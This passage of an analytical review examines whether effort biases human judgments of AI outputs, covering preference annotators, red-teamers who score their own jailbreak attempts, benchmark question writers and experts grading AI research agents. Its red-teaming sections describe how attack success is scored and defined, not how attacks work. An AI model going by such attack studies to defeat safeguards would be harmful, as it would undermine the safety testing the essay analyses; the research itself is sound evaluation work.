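When annotators have to explain a judgment, the content of the explanation can also matter more than the effort of writing it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to common-sense questions, along with short arguments written by GPT-4o, and asked them to rate each answer's plausibility on a five-point scale. Compared with ratings from an earlier study that showed no arguments, an argument against the answer lowered the average by 0.94 points in one set of questions and 0.76 in the other. An argument in favor raised the ratings of incorrect answers by nearly half a point but lowered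 those of correct answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. Every argument added to the reading, so effort alone can't explain why the ratings moved in different directions. An annotator who writes down a reason for preferring a response may likewise become more convinced by the reason itself, however easy it was to write, but this is an inference, because the raters in this study read arguments and didn't write their own.

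Making the work easier can also raise agreement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 people labeled events in videos, half of the time with AI suggestions that they could edit. The suggestions cut the average time by 23 percent, from 190 to 146 seconds, and the annotators' labels became more alike. People may have marked the start and end of events less haphazardly, or the suggestions may have swayed them all in the same way. Agreement rose both when Kutlu and colleagues added work and when Gutiérrez and colleagues removed it, so it is a poor measure of how effort affects judgment.

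### Accepting errors to avoid typing

Extra work can also make people more lenient toward AI for a reason unrelated to effort justification. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures and made some of them wrong. To reject a figure, half of the workers only had to click, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Workers who had to type rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones.

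The workers who had to type also rejected fewer figures that were right. The results covered seven figures per person, four wrong and three right. Overall accuracy was 68 percent among workers who had to type and 66 percent among the others, but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. So the requirement made people more reluctant to say that the AI was wrong, whether or not it was, without making them less accurate overall.

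This is effort avoidance, not effort justification, because workers had not yet done the typing and could skip it by accepting the figure. Someone who accepts a wrong number to avoid correcting it needn't think the number is good. Under effort justification, workers who had found and typed a correction would become attached to it.

Effort justification and avoidance of extra work could easily look alike in a preference dataset, since in both cases more work goes with more favorable judgments of AI. Suppose an interface asks annotators to write an explanation only when they say that both responses are bad. They will probably say so less often, and someone comparing this interface with an easier one might conclude that hard work makes people like AI responses more. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the AI's work and another correct it, so that no answer requires more work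 from the judge than any other.

The chance of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't improve accuracy, and it made little difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Attitudes toward AI mattered more, with skeptical workers catching more of the errors than those who viewed it favorably. This could distort a study of effort if, for example, skeptics also tend to read more slowly.

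### What annotation times can show

The same experiment shows why annotation times are hard to interpret. The time workers spent on the task was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (below 0.04). After adjusting for age, attitudes and other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer were more accurate and caught more wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. But accuracy was slightly lower on the tables where people spent more time, excluding two tables that most people got wrong.

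So a slow worker may be careful, but when a table slows everyone down, it is probably hard. De Langis and colleagues' comparison of annotators who agreed and disagreed mixes these two kinds of slowness, as would any analysis that pools response times from many people and items.

Detailed logs also did little to help predict what an individual would choose. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, again using Anthropic's preference data. They showed language models some of a person's earlier judgments and asked them to predict that person's other answers, which could be either response or neutral. The models' average accuracy depended on what else they saw:

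| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgments only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and logs of clicks and timing | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and the annotator's spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The logs made the predictions worse. He and colleagues caution that the format, a long list of individual events, may be the cause, and that simple summaries such as total reading time might work better. Annotators gave their spoken reasons afterward, while watching a replay of their own work, so they may partly have been rationalizing choices they had made for other reasons.

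### Why annotators choose longer answers

Annotators' preference for longer responses is the known bias that looks most like effort justification, because longer responses take more work to read. The bias is usually modest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favoring length matches about 57 percent of people's choices in two collections of chatbot comparisons, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where guessing would match about half. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses are only slightly longer on average. But the preference can be much stronger. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people judging relevance in Hindi favored the longer response 85.6 percent of the time.

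A longer answer may be better because it includes another example or a warning that the shorter one leaves out. Researchers have found it hard to separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs generated to differ in quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3 percent of pairs. People chose the better output only 66.9 percent of the time, so they can't have been following length alone. The researchers then produced long versions of the weaker outputs and had 12 of the original annotators judge 300 pairs again. They acknowledge that the added text may have contained useful analysis, so even this design doesn't isolate length.

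Annotators can also prefer longer answers when the extra length doesn't add quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared people's preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of the answers' safety and accuracy. The preferred answers were systematically longer but no better on the measures that mattered for safety. This suggests a bias toward length, though not necessarily effort justification. Annotators may instead be using the effort heuristic, treating length as a sign that the writer was thorough, which they could do at a glance without reading the answer.

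The way people read long answers fits this explanation better. PreferRead's annotators tended to skip the ends of responses, so an annotator who favors a 400-word answer may never have made the effort that effort justification requires. AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human annotators, often prefer longer answers too. In PRIMEAPE, when people called two responses equally good and an AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7 percent of the time. AI judges may have learned this preference from human ones, so their behavior isn't independent evidence about people. But it does show that a judge can favor length for reasons unrelated to the tedium of reading.

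No study described here shows that annotators prefer long answers because reading them takes effort. For now, better explanations are that long answers contain more content and that they look thorough, both of which would also apply to annotators who skim.

### How much disagreement is left for effort to explain

The most thorough study of why annotators disagree is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favored different responses in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned one or more likely causes to each:

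| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response is | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
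| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset because many disagreements had more than one cause. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People could easily disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

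Effort may still explain some of the disagreements in the table, however. The researchers assigned causes by reading the prompts and responses, so they could not tell whether an annotator was tired or had spent ten minutes on the item. If someone at the end of a long shift picked the 53-word answer because they didn't want to read the other one, the disagreement would count as one about length. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors and notes that they can interact. Effort is an example of this interaction, since it depends on the length of the text, the demands of the interface and the annotator's patience.

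Annotators also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where a person had given very different scores to the same response to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also compared each person's harmfulness ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording in another dataset, PluriHarms. The ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7 percent of these comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

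Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of this to people having no settled opinion and making one up when asked. Some of it could be inattention, although they report that it persists among annotators who pass attention checks. Inattention would mean too little effort, whereas effort justification would affect annotators who had put in a lot.

People also disagree because of consistent personal habits. Ten of He and colleagues' annotators judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, and those who often answered "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). Someone who dislikes taking sides will differ from a more decisive colleague on many items, however long either spends reading.

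PreferRead allows a rough estimate of how closely reading effort is related to disagreement. With three annotators for each of 1,000 items, there were about 3,000 pairs of annotators to compare. De Langis and colleagues report a t statistic of 2.73 for the difference in reading speed, which one can convert into a share of the variation:

share = t² / (t² + number of pairs − 2) = 2.73² / (2.73² + 2,998) ≈ 0.0025

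Reading speed accounted for about 0.25 percent of the variation in whether two annotators agreed, and the number of moves between sections accounted for about 0.4 percent. Mouse tracking is an imprecise measure of effort, so the true relationship may be stronger. But these figures also include any part due to hard items, so the effect of effort on judgment may be even smaller.

This estimate covers only differences between annotators, so it would miss a tendency they all shared, such as overrating a long answer after working through it. What annotators did before judging also did not vary in PreferRead, and that matters more to effort justification than how fast they read.

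## Red-teamers who score their own attacks

Unlike most preference annotators, red-teamers often choose what they want the model to do, spend a session trying to make it happen, and then decide whether they succeeded. If effort changes how people judge AI outputs, self-scored red-teaming is a likely place to find the effect.

### Why effort could raise or lower the score

Suppose a red-teamer spends forty minutes trying to get a chatbot to insult a politician, and gets one mildly rude sentence. Effort justification would lead them to decide that the sentence is quite insulting. Pride in the attack would also raise the score, as it may have for the people who overrated their own AI images. The wording of the question may raise scores further. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers how successful they had been, so workers who gave a 0 were judging their own performance as well as the chatbot's.

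Other factors could lower the score. A red-teamer who has watched the chatbot decline again and again may conclude that its defenses are strong. If they wanted a tirade, they may count one rude sentence as a failure, while a reader with no such goal notices only that the chatbot insulted a politician. After forty minutes of unpleasant text, the red-teamer may also hardly notice a mild insult.

Which tendency wins may depend on whether the red-teamer wants the attack to succeed or is only testing the defenses. To separate the two predictions, researchers could fit a simple equation, calling the person who carried out the attack its author:

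author's score − reviewers' average score = a + b × effort

Here a is how much more generously authors score an attack than reviewers do when the attack took no effort, and b is how much that gap changes with each extra minute of work. Under effort justification, b should be positive, but it should be negative if authors take the difficulty of an attack as a sign that the defense is strong. The average gap isn't enough to tell which is happening, because authors might be generous about all their attacks, including the easy ones.

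### Nearly 39,000 self-scored attacks

The study by Ganguli and colleagues is the main historical source of scores that red-teamers gave their own attacks. Its crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022 and reported that about 35 percent succeeded. About 50 workers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the scores largely reflect the habits of a small group.

Ganguli and colleagues then had three reviewers score each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale, 500 from each of two versions of their largest model. The kappas given earlier, 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 for success (a score of 3 or 4) versus failure, measure agreement among the three reviewers and the attack's author. Leaving out the author raised both kappas modestly, with the one for success versus failure rising to 0.55.

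These figures allow a rough estimate of how well authors agreed with reviewers. Four raters make six pairs, three of which include the author. Fleiss's kappa depends on the average agreement across pairs, so if chance agreement stays about the same without the author:

0.49 ≈ (0.55 + author–reviewer kappa) / 2

This gives an author–reviewer kappa of about 0.43. If 35 percent of attacks count as successes, two reviewers would agree on about 80 of every 100 attacks, and an author and a reviewer on about 74.

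So authors differed from reviewers somewhat more than reviewers differed from one another. But the figures don't show whether authors were more generous or harsher. In each column of this invented example, an author and a reviewer agree on 74 of 100 attacks, and the reviewer counts 35 successes:

| | Generous author | Neutral author | Harsh author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the author says "success" | 18 | 13 | 8 |
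| Only the reviewer says "success" | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Successes the author counts | 45 | 35 | 25 |

Average scores for authors and reviewers would settle the question of direction, but Ganguli and colleagues don't report them.

### Other reasons for the gap

Even a clear difference between red-teamers' and reviewers' average scores could have nothing to do with effort. The red-teamers knew what they were trying to get and had written a short description of their plan before they started. A reviewer might miss the point of a subtle attack, or see harm in a reply that the red-teamer considered a failure.

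The two groups also worked under different conditions. Of the 324 authors, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The reviewers all came from Upwork and shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and discuss examples. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so those discussions may have given the reviewers a common standard that most authors never heard about. That alone could explain why the reviewers agreed more with one another.

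Authors and reviewers were also paid differently. Authors on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whatever scores they gave, while reviewers earned at least $20 an hour. The flat fee gave authors no direct reason to inflate their scores, but it did reward them for finishing quickly, and hasty scores may simply be less accurate. Judging some attacks also took expertise that neither group necessarily had, such as the knowledge needed to tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon would work.

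### What conversation length could show

The public dataset includes the transcripts, the authors' scores and an anonymous number for each worker, but not the reviewers' success scores, so other researchers can't use it to calculate the average gap. It does include an automated harmlessness score for each transcript, so they could check whether authors rated long conversations as more successful than that score would predict. Ganguli and colleagues don't report this analysis.

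The result would be hard to interpret, because workers decided when to stop. Some may stop as soon as they succeed, which makes short conversations look successful, while others may continue because they are making progress, which makes long conversations look successful too. Most conversations also had only one to four turns, so the data contain little variation in effort. The automated score came from a model trained on red-teamers' own choices between replies, so it may share some of their biases.

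One published result looks a little like an effect of effort, though there is a simpler explanation. According to the automated scores, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, but the red-teamers' own scores showed no clear trend with size. If red-teamers gave more credit for a weak reply when the model had resisted strongly, their scores would hide some of the larger models' advantage. However, the researchers had trained those models to do well on the same automated score, so it may have exaggerated their improvement.

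Longer, harder attacks would make a better test. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people attacked a model for up to 45 minutes each. Their attacks averaged 6.7 turns, and the longest took 26. Of the six aspects of workload they rated, effort scored highest, at 8.40, compared with 5.75 for frustration. Of their 82 attempts, 52 counted as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. Effort could influence scores most in the ambiguous cases, but 14 are far too few to detect an effect.

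### How much depends on the definition of success

The definition of success can change results a great deal, even when nobody involved has worked on the attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an original definition of harm in only five and no definition in 23. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated evaluator.

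Wan and colleagues then applied eight automated evaluators from these papers to the same outputs. One evaluator looked only for phrases that models use when refusing, and counted any reply without them as a successful attack. The others were AI models that classified or scored the replies. When asked for fake news, one chatbot wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as a harmless parody.

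For one type of attack, a researcher also labeled all 1,040 replies by hand, 520 from each of two models. The hand labels gave success rates of 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3, a difference well within chance. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
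| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Only the difference for OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and part of it came from the evaluator's mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the researcher had not counted, but 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. The hand labels are also imperfect, because they came from one person who couldn't check every claim.

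All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10. They split on the other 112. Counting only the unanimous successes gives a success rate of 1 percent, while including every disputed reply raises it to nearly 12 percent. A red-teamer could therefore inflate a success rate considerably without calling an obvious failure a success. If effort affects self-scores, it probably does so mainly in doubtful cases like these.

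The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff for success. When Wan and colleagues used an evaluator that scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. An evaluator that scored from 0 to 10 was much less sensitive to the cutoff because most of its scores were at one end of the scale or the other. The crowdworkers' self-scores also clustered at the ends of their scale, 0 and 4. If effort added one point to some of those scores, few failures would therefore have become successes, though the average could have risen.

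### Separate judges in a government pilot

A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) provides the closest recent comparison of red-teamers' own reports with independent judgments. Red-teamers tried to make chatbots break simple rules, such as a ban on revealing the plot of a television show. They then reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and how much effort success had required, on a scale from 1 to 5. Separate annotators read the conversations and judged whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

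NIST published example scores for three chatbots on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. These are the two most comparable questions:

| Chatbot's task | Red-teamers: successful attacks | Annotators: broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planning travel | 1.98 | 3.87 |
| Discussing television without spoilers | 3.13 | 5.40 |
| Planning meals | 1.89 | 4.24 |

The annotators' scores are higher than the red-teamers' in every case, which is the opposite of what effort justification predicts. However, the two groups may have been counting different things. If a red-teamer makes five attempts in one conversation and one works, they report one success in five, while an annotator may mark the whole conversation as a violation. That could produce the gap even if the two groups agreed about every reply. NIST plans to align the two sets of questions.

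Independent judges were often unsure too. When asked in the first round of annotation whether the chatbot had broken a rule, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

The red-teamers' opinions still affected the results. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method of combining different kinds of evidence step by step into an overall score. In NIST's examples, the red-teaming score matches a simple average of the annotators' labels and the red-teamers' perceptions. For the travel chatbot, these were 3.52 and 2.24, which average 2.88. Its overall score was also 2.88, so any bias in the red-teamers' answers would have shifted that score by half as much.

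Since the pilot recorded effort, self-reported success and independent judgments, researchers could estimate b from its data. The effort question isn't ideal, because it asks how much effort the attacks required. A red-teamer who gave up after two minutes might still answer "very high" because the chatbot seemed impossible to break.

### Prizes and bounties

Red-teamers who are rewarded for success have a reason to inflate their scores, no matter how hard they worked. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. Pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts, and some organizers added rewards for performance. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise with 457 participants in which the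 reward was a chance to join another event. The organizers chose the red team for that in-person event from the 30 highest scorers.

Feffer and colleagues found competitions that discouraged long attacks by basing scores partly on the number of turns. One gave no points to attacks over a set limit. Red-teamers in these competitions have little to gain from overrating a long attack.

Selection makes it harder to study how effort affects scoring in these programs. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a system built to block harmful requests. It had an AI model grade applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted those with the highest scores. If such recruits report more successes than ordinary crowdworkers, they may be overrating their hard work, or they may be more skilled.

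Organizers who pay for successful attacks have a reason to let someone other than the attacker judge success, much as a software company checks a reported flaw before paying a bounty. This keeps red-teamers' opinions out of the final score, but human review is expensive in large contests. One competition that NIST describes drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people. Organizers who use automated evaluators at that scale must deal with the disagreements that Wan and colleagues found.

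Effort can also influence which attacks reach the judges. After ten hours of work, a red-teamer may submit a doubtful result that they would have dropped after ten minutes. That mostly wastes the judges' time, since they can reject it. A red-teamer may also take the long struggle as proof of a strong defense and not submit a partial success. This is worse, because the judges never learn about the weakness.

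## Question writers and expert graders: judging difficulty and judging AI work

Red-teamers want a model to give in, while people who write test questions for AI models usually want the models to fail. Both end up judging something they worked on. A physicist who has spent two days on a problem may have to say how hard it is. Another physicist may have to grade an AI's attempt at a research question that took him a year.

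### How writing a question could change its author's view

Effort justification would lead the first physicist to overrate the worth of her problem. If she set out to stump a model, she would value the problem for being hard, so she would probably overrate its difficulty too.

The curse of knowledge has the opposite effect. People who know something tend to misjudge how things look to people who don't. After two days, the physicist knows which approximation makes the problem manageable, and may forget that finding it is most of the work. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to do an unfamiliar task. Experts underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did, and techniques meant to correct the error did little to improve the experts' predictions.

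A writer's sense of effort can also be good evidence of a question's difficulty. Kelley and Jacoby (1996), in *Adult Egocentrism*, had people judge how hard anagrams would be for others. People who had to solve the anagrams first could judge by how long they had struggled. Those who saw the answers alongside the anagrams couldn't do this, and their judgments were less accurate.

The clue comes from solving a question, though, and writing one is a different job. Many of the physicists who supplied problems to Chandra and colleagues took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed some of its parameters, so they could get the new answer by modifying code they already had. Anyone else would need to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it. A writer can also spend two days removing ambiguities from an easy question.

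Research on school tests suggests that even experienced judges are poor at estimating how hard a question is. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), Impara and Plake asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own students would do on each question of a district science test. The teachers were not very accurate, and they did worse when estimating for borderline students than for the whole class. Nathan and Koedinger found in 2000 that high school teachers tended to expect algebra story problems to be harder than the equivalent equations, but students did better on the story problems. That looks like the curse of knowledge, since equations seem easy only to people who already read them fluently. These teachers were judging difficulty for children they knew, and someone writing questions for an AI model has much less information to work from.

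### Asking other people to try the questions

Developers can have other people attempt a question instead of relying on the writer's opinion of how hard it is. Rein, Hou and colleagues did this for *GPQA* (2023), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had PhDs or were working toward them. Other experts in the same fields answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average.

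GPQA is considered difficult mainly because people who hadn't written the questions got them wrong. Writers also earned bonuses when experts answered correctly and people outside the field didn't, so they gained nothing by overrating a question.

The public data would allow a fairly direct test of effort justification. For each question, they include the writer's difficulty estimate, the time the writer reported spending on it, and whether each validator answered correctly. Researchers could check whether, among questions that validators answered equally well, writers gave higher difficulty estimates to those that took longer to write. But only a handful of people validated each question, so their accuracy is a rough measure of its difficulty and can't fully adjust for it. If hard questions take longer to write, some link between writing time and estimated difficulty would therefore remain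 even if no writer was biased.

GPQA is no longer a useful test of leading models. GPT-4 scored about 39 percent when the benchmark came out. By late 2025, the best models scored above 90 percent on its "Diamond" subset, the questions that experts answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong.

### Estimating difficulty in hours

Epoch AI's FrontierMath relies more on its contributors' judgment. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), over 70 mathematicians contributed, and all the problems were new and unpublished. Contributors rated each problem on the background knowledge it required (from 1 to 5), the hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the hours needed to carry them out. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems and the ratings.

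An estimate in hours is better than a vague label because someone can check it by timing the task. Vidgen and colleagues timed 96 of their professional tasks and found that the writers' estimates were about 24 percent too high on average. Effort justification would lead to overestimates, but the writers may instead have been allowing for interruptions or for colleagues slower than the ones who took part.

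Errors like these carry straight through to a well-known measure of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50 percent. If every t is 24 percent too high, the curve fits equally well with an h that is also 24 percent too high.

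METR limits this problem by timing people as they do the tasks. In its original 2025 study, researchers had to estimate the time for only about one task in eight. But the measured times depend on what people already know. On a small set of real issues from METR's own software, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A maintainer who relied on experience could therefore underestimate a contractor's time by a factor of ten because of the curse of knowledge, without any bias from effort.

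METR's RE-Bench shows a similar pattern in scores rather than hours. Wijk and colleagues (2025) describe 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems. Experts made some progress in 82 percent of attempts, but matched or beat a strong reference solution in only 24 percent. A designer who judged the tasks by how natural the reference solution seemed would have expected far more people to reach it.

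### Questions that are hard because the answer key is wrong

Everyone can also get a question wrong because its official answer is false. Humanity's Last Exam was especially exposed to this problem. Its organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first tested their questions on leading models, and only the questions the models got wrong went on to human reviewers.

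This filter lets through nearly every question with a wrong answer key. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5 percent of the attempts had wrong keys and the models missed all of those questions, 3,500 of the questions that reached reviewers, or 27 percent, would have wrong keys. Reviewers had a few minutes for each question.

Later audits found errors, as expected. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, found that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's own team put the rate of expert disagreement for biology, chemistry and health at about 18 percent. Such errors can greatly lower a model's score. The physics audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* attributed 86 of 98 apparent failures to the benchmark. The raw score was 104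 out of 202, or 51 percent. Without those 86 questions and four that the audit attributed neither to the benchmark nor to the model, it was 104 out of 112, or 93 percent.

Effort may have had little to do with these mistakes. The prizes rewarded speed and volume as well as care, and a generous prize gives a writer less need to justify the effort. But the audits do show how an invested writer could be misled. When a model disagrees with the answer key, someone who has worked for two days on a question and expects it to be hard will naturally take the disagreement as proof of difficulty. That inference becomes less reliable as models improve, because they get fewer sound questions wrong but are still marked wrong on all of the broken ones.

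### Whether the ratings predict who solves what

Question writers seem to be reasonably good at setting broad difficulty levels. *FATE* (2025) is a series of algebra benchmarks designed to increase in difficulty. In a test of two of the levels, people solved 73 percent of the problems in FATE-H and 21 percent of those in FATE-X, which was meant to be harder. AI models showed a similar drop. It is much easier to predict a gap that large between whole sets than to rank individual questions, which Impara and Plake's teachers struggled to do.

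Forecasts of what models would solve have been much worse. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a FrontierMath contributor recalls that when the first three tiers were ready, people felt that models would not exceed 5 percent for years. Within months, models scored between 10 and 25 percent. Epoch AI responded with a harder fourth tier and flew thirty people, including this contributor, to Berkeley in May 2025 to work on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now reports a Tier 4 score of 98 percent for that model.

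The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems may have rated their difficulty for people quite accurately. When Epoch AI had eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists work on 23 of the problems in 2025, the average team solved 19 percent. The mathematicians' mistake was about how fast models would improve. Many people who had never written a problem made the same mistake, so attachment to their own problems may not explain it. The answer format may also have misled them. Every answer had to be a single exact number of about twenty digits, which makes guessing hopeless but also means that each problem ends in a calculation.

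The time a task takes people is a weak predictor of AI success elsewhere too. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, longer projects were no harder for AI. Once a model solves 98 percent of a set, its results vary too little for difficulty ratings to predict much.

TheoPhysEval comes closest to providing an author's difficulty rating that conflicts with the results. Chandra and colleagues looked through other collections of physics problems and thought their own were more advanced on average, yet models scored higher on theirs. They may have overrated problems that they and their colleagues had supplied and refined. But they suggest that inaccurate grading lowers scores on some of the other benchmarks, which the audit of Humanity's Last Exam makes quite believable. They also asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of, but kept those that AI agents could solve. A benchmark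 that discards every solved problem will produce lower scores even if its problems are less advanced.

### Grading an AI's attempt at one's own research question

The graders with the largest investment are probably the researchers who reviewed an AI agent's work on the central question of their own unpublished paper, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used two such papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a particular kind of model has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for experiments. The researchers reviewed the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

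Both agents handled the engineering but made little progress on the questions. The reviewers gave these scores:

| | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. They were also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team had cowritten one of the two original papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might prefer their own approach. They add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a view that these results support.

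There are several reasons to expect the reviewers to judge the agents' papers harshly. Effort justification would raise their opinion of their own work, which might make an agent's paper look worse by comparison. It wouldn't directly affect their opinion of the agents' papers, since they hadn't worked to obtain them. The reviewers were also committed to a method, much as managers appraising a candidate they had turned down are committed to their earlier decision.

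The details of the reviews, however, show little sign of a grudge. The reviewer of the personas paper gave it 3 out of 4 for originality. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. A stranger could also check their main objections. David Africa complained that the five main traits in the personas paper seemed hand-picked, and Viet Nguyen complained that the other agent had concluded that no signal could work after testing a few. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have got them rejected.

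AI reviewers provide a partial check because they didn't have months of their own work to defend. Each agent sent its drafts to a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems, including the hand-picked traits. But one of the outside AI tools recommended acceptance for early drafts. Since neither paper was any good, Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the reviewing agent recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

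The reviewing agent mostly returned a "weak reject," milder than the human verdicts of "reject" and "strong reject." Kirgis and colleagues interpret this as the AI being too lenient, but the same gap would appear if the authors who gave the human verdicts were too harsh. An expert who had never worked on either question could have helped decide between these explanations, ideally by reviewing the agents' papers mixed in with human ones without knowing which were which.

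One such expert per paper wouldn't have been enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and roughly half of the variation in scores was subjective. With that much noise, a one-point difference between an author's and an outsider's scores on two papers would be almost no evidence of an effect of investment.

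Even so, bias is unlikely to have changed the verdicts. The six-point scale runs evenly from strong reject to strong accept, with acceptance beginning at 4, so to turn acceptances into rejections, the reviewers would have had to mark the papers down by two and three points. Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median estimate of 30 percent for the chance of a weak accept or better, so rejection surprised few of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without depending on anyone's opinion. It asked agents to invent a training method and compared the method's measured performance with that of a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

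### Grading against a key the expert wrote

In TheoPhysEval, four moderators graded the agents, and two of them had also contributed problems. They compared each final answer with the problem author's, and had arranged for nearly every answer to be a number or a list of numbers. Some problems originally asked for a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so the moderators supplied values to plug in. When a grader only has to check whether two numbers match, it hardly matters whether they wrote the problem or know which agent produced the answer.

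Bias was more likely to enter through the answer key, which the authors had worked out themselves. But when GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed errors in the key, the authors corrected them. The effort they had put into their solutions didn't make them cling to them, though a physicist faced with a clear error in a calculation has little room to argue. The researchers who reviewed the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues were making judgments that couldn't be settled by checking a calculation.

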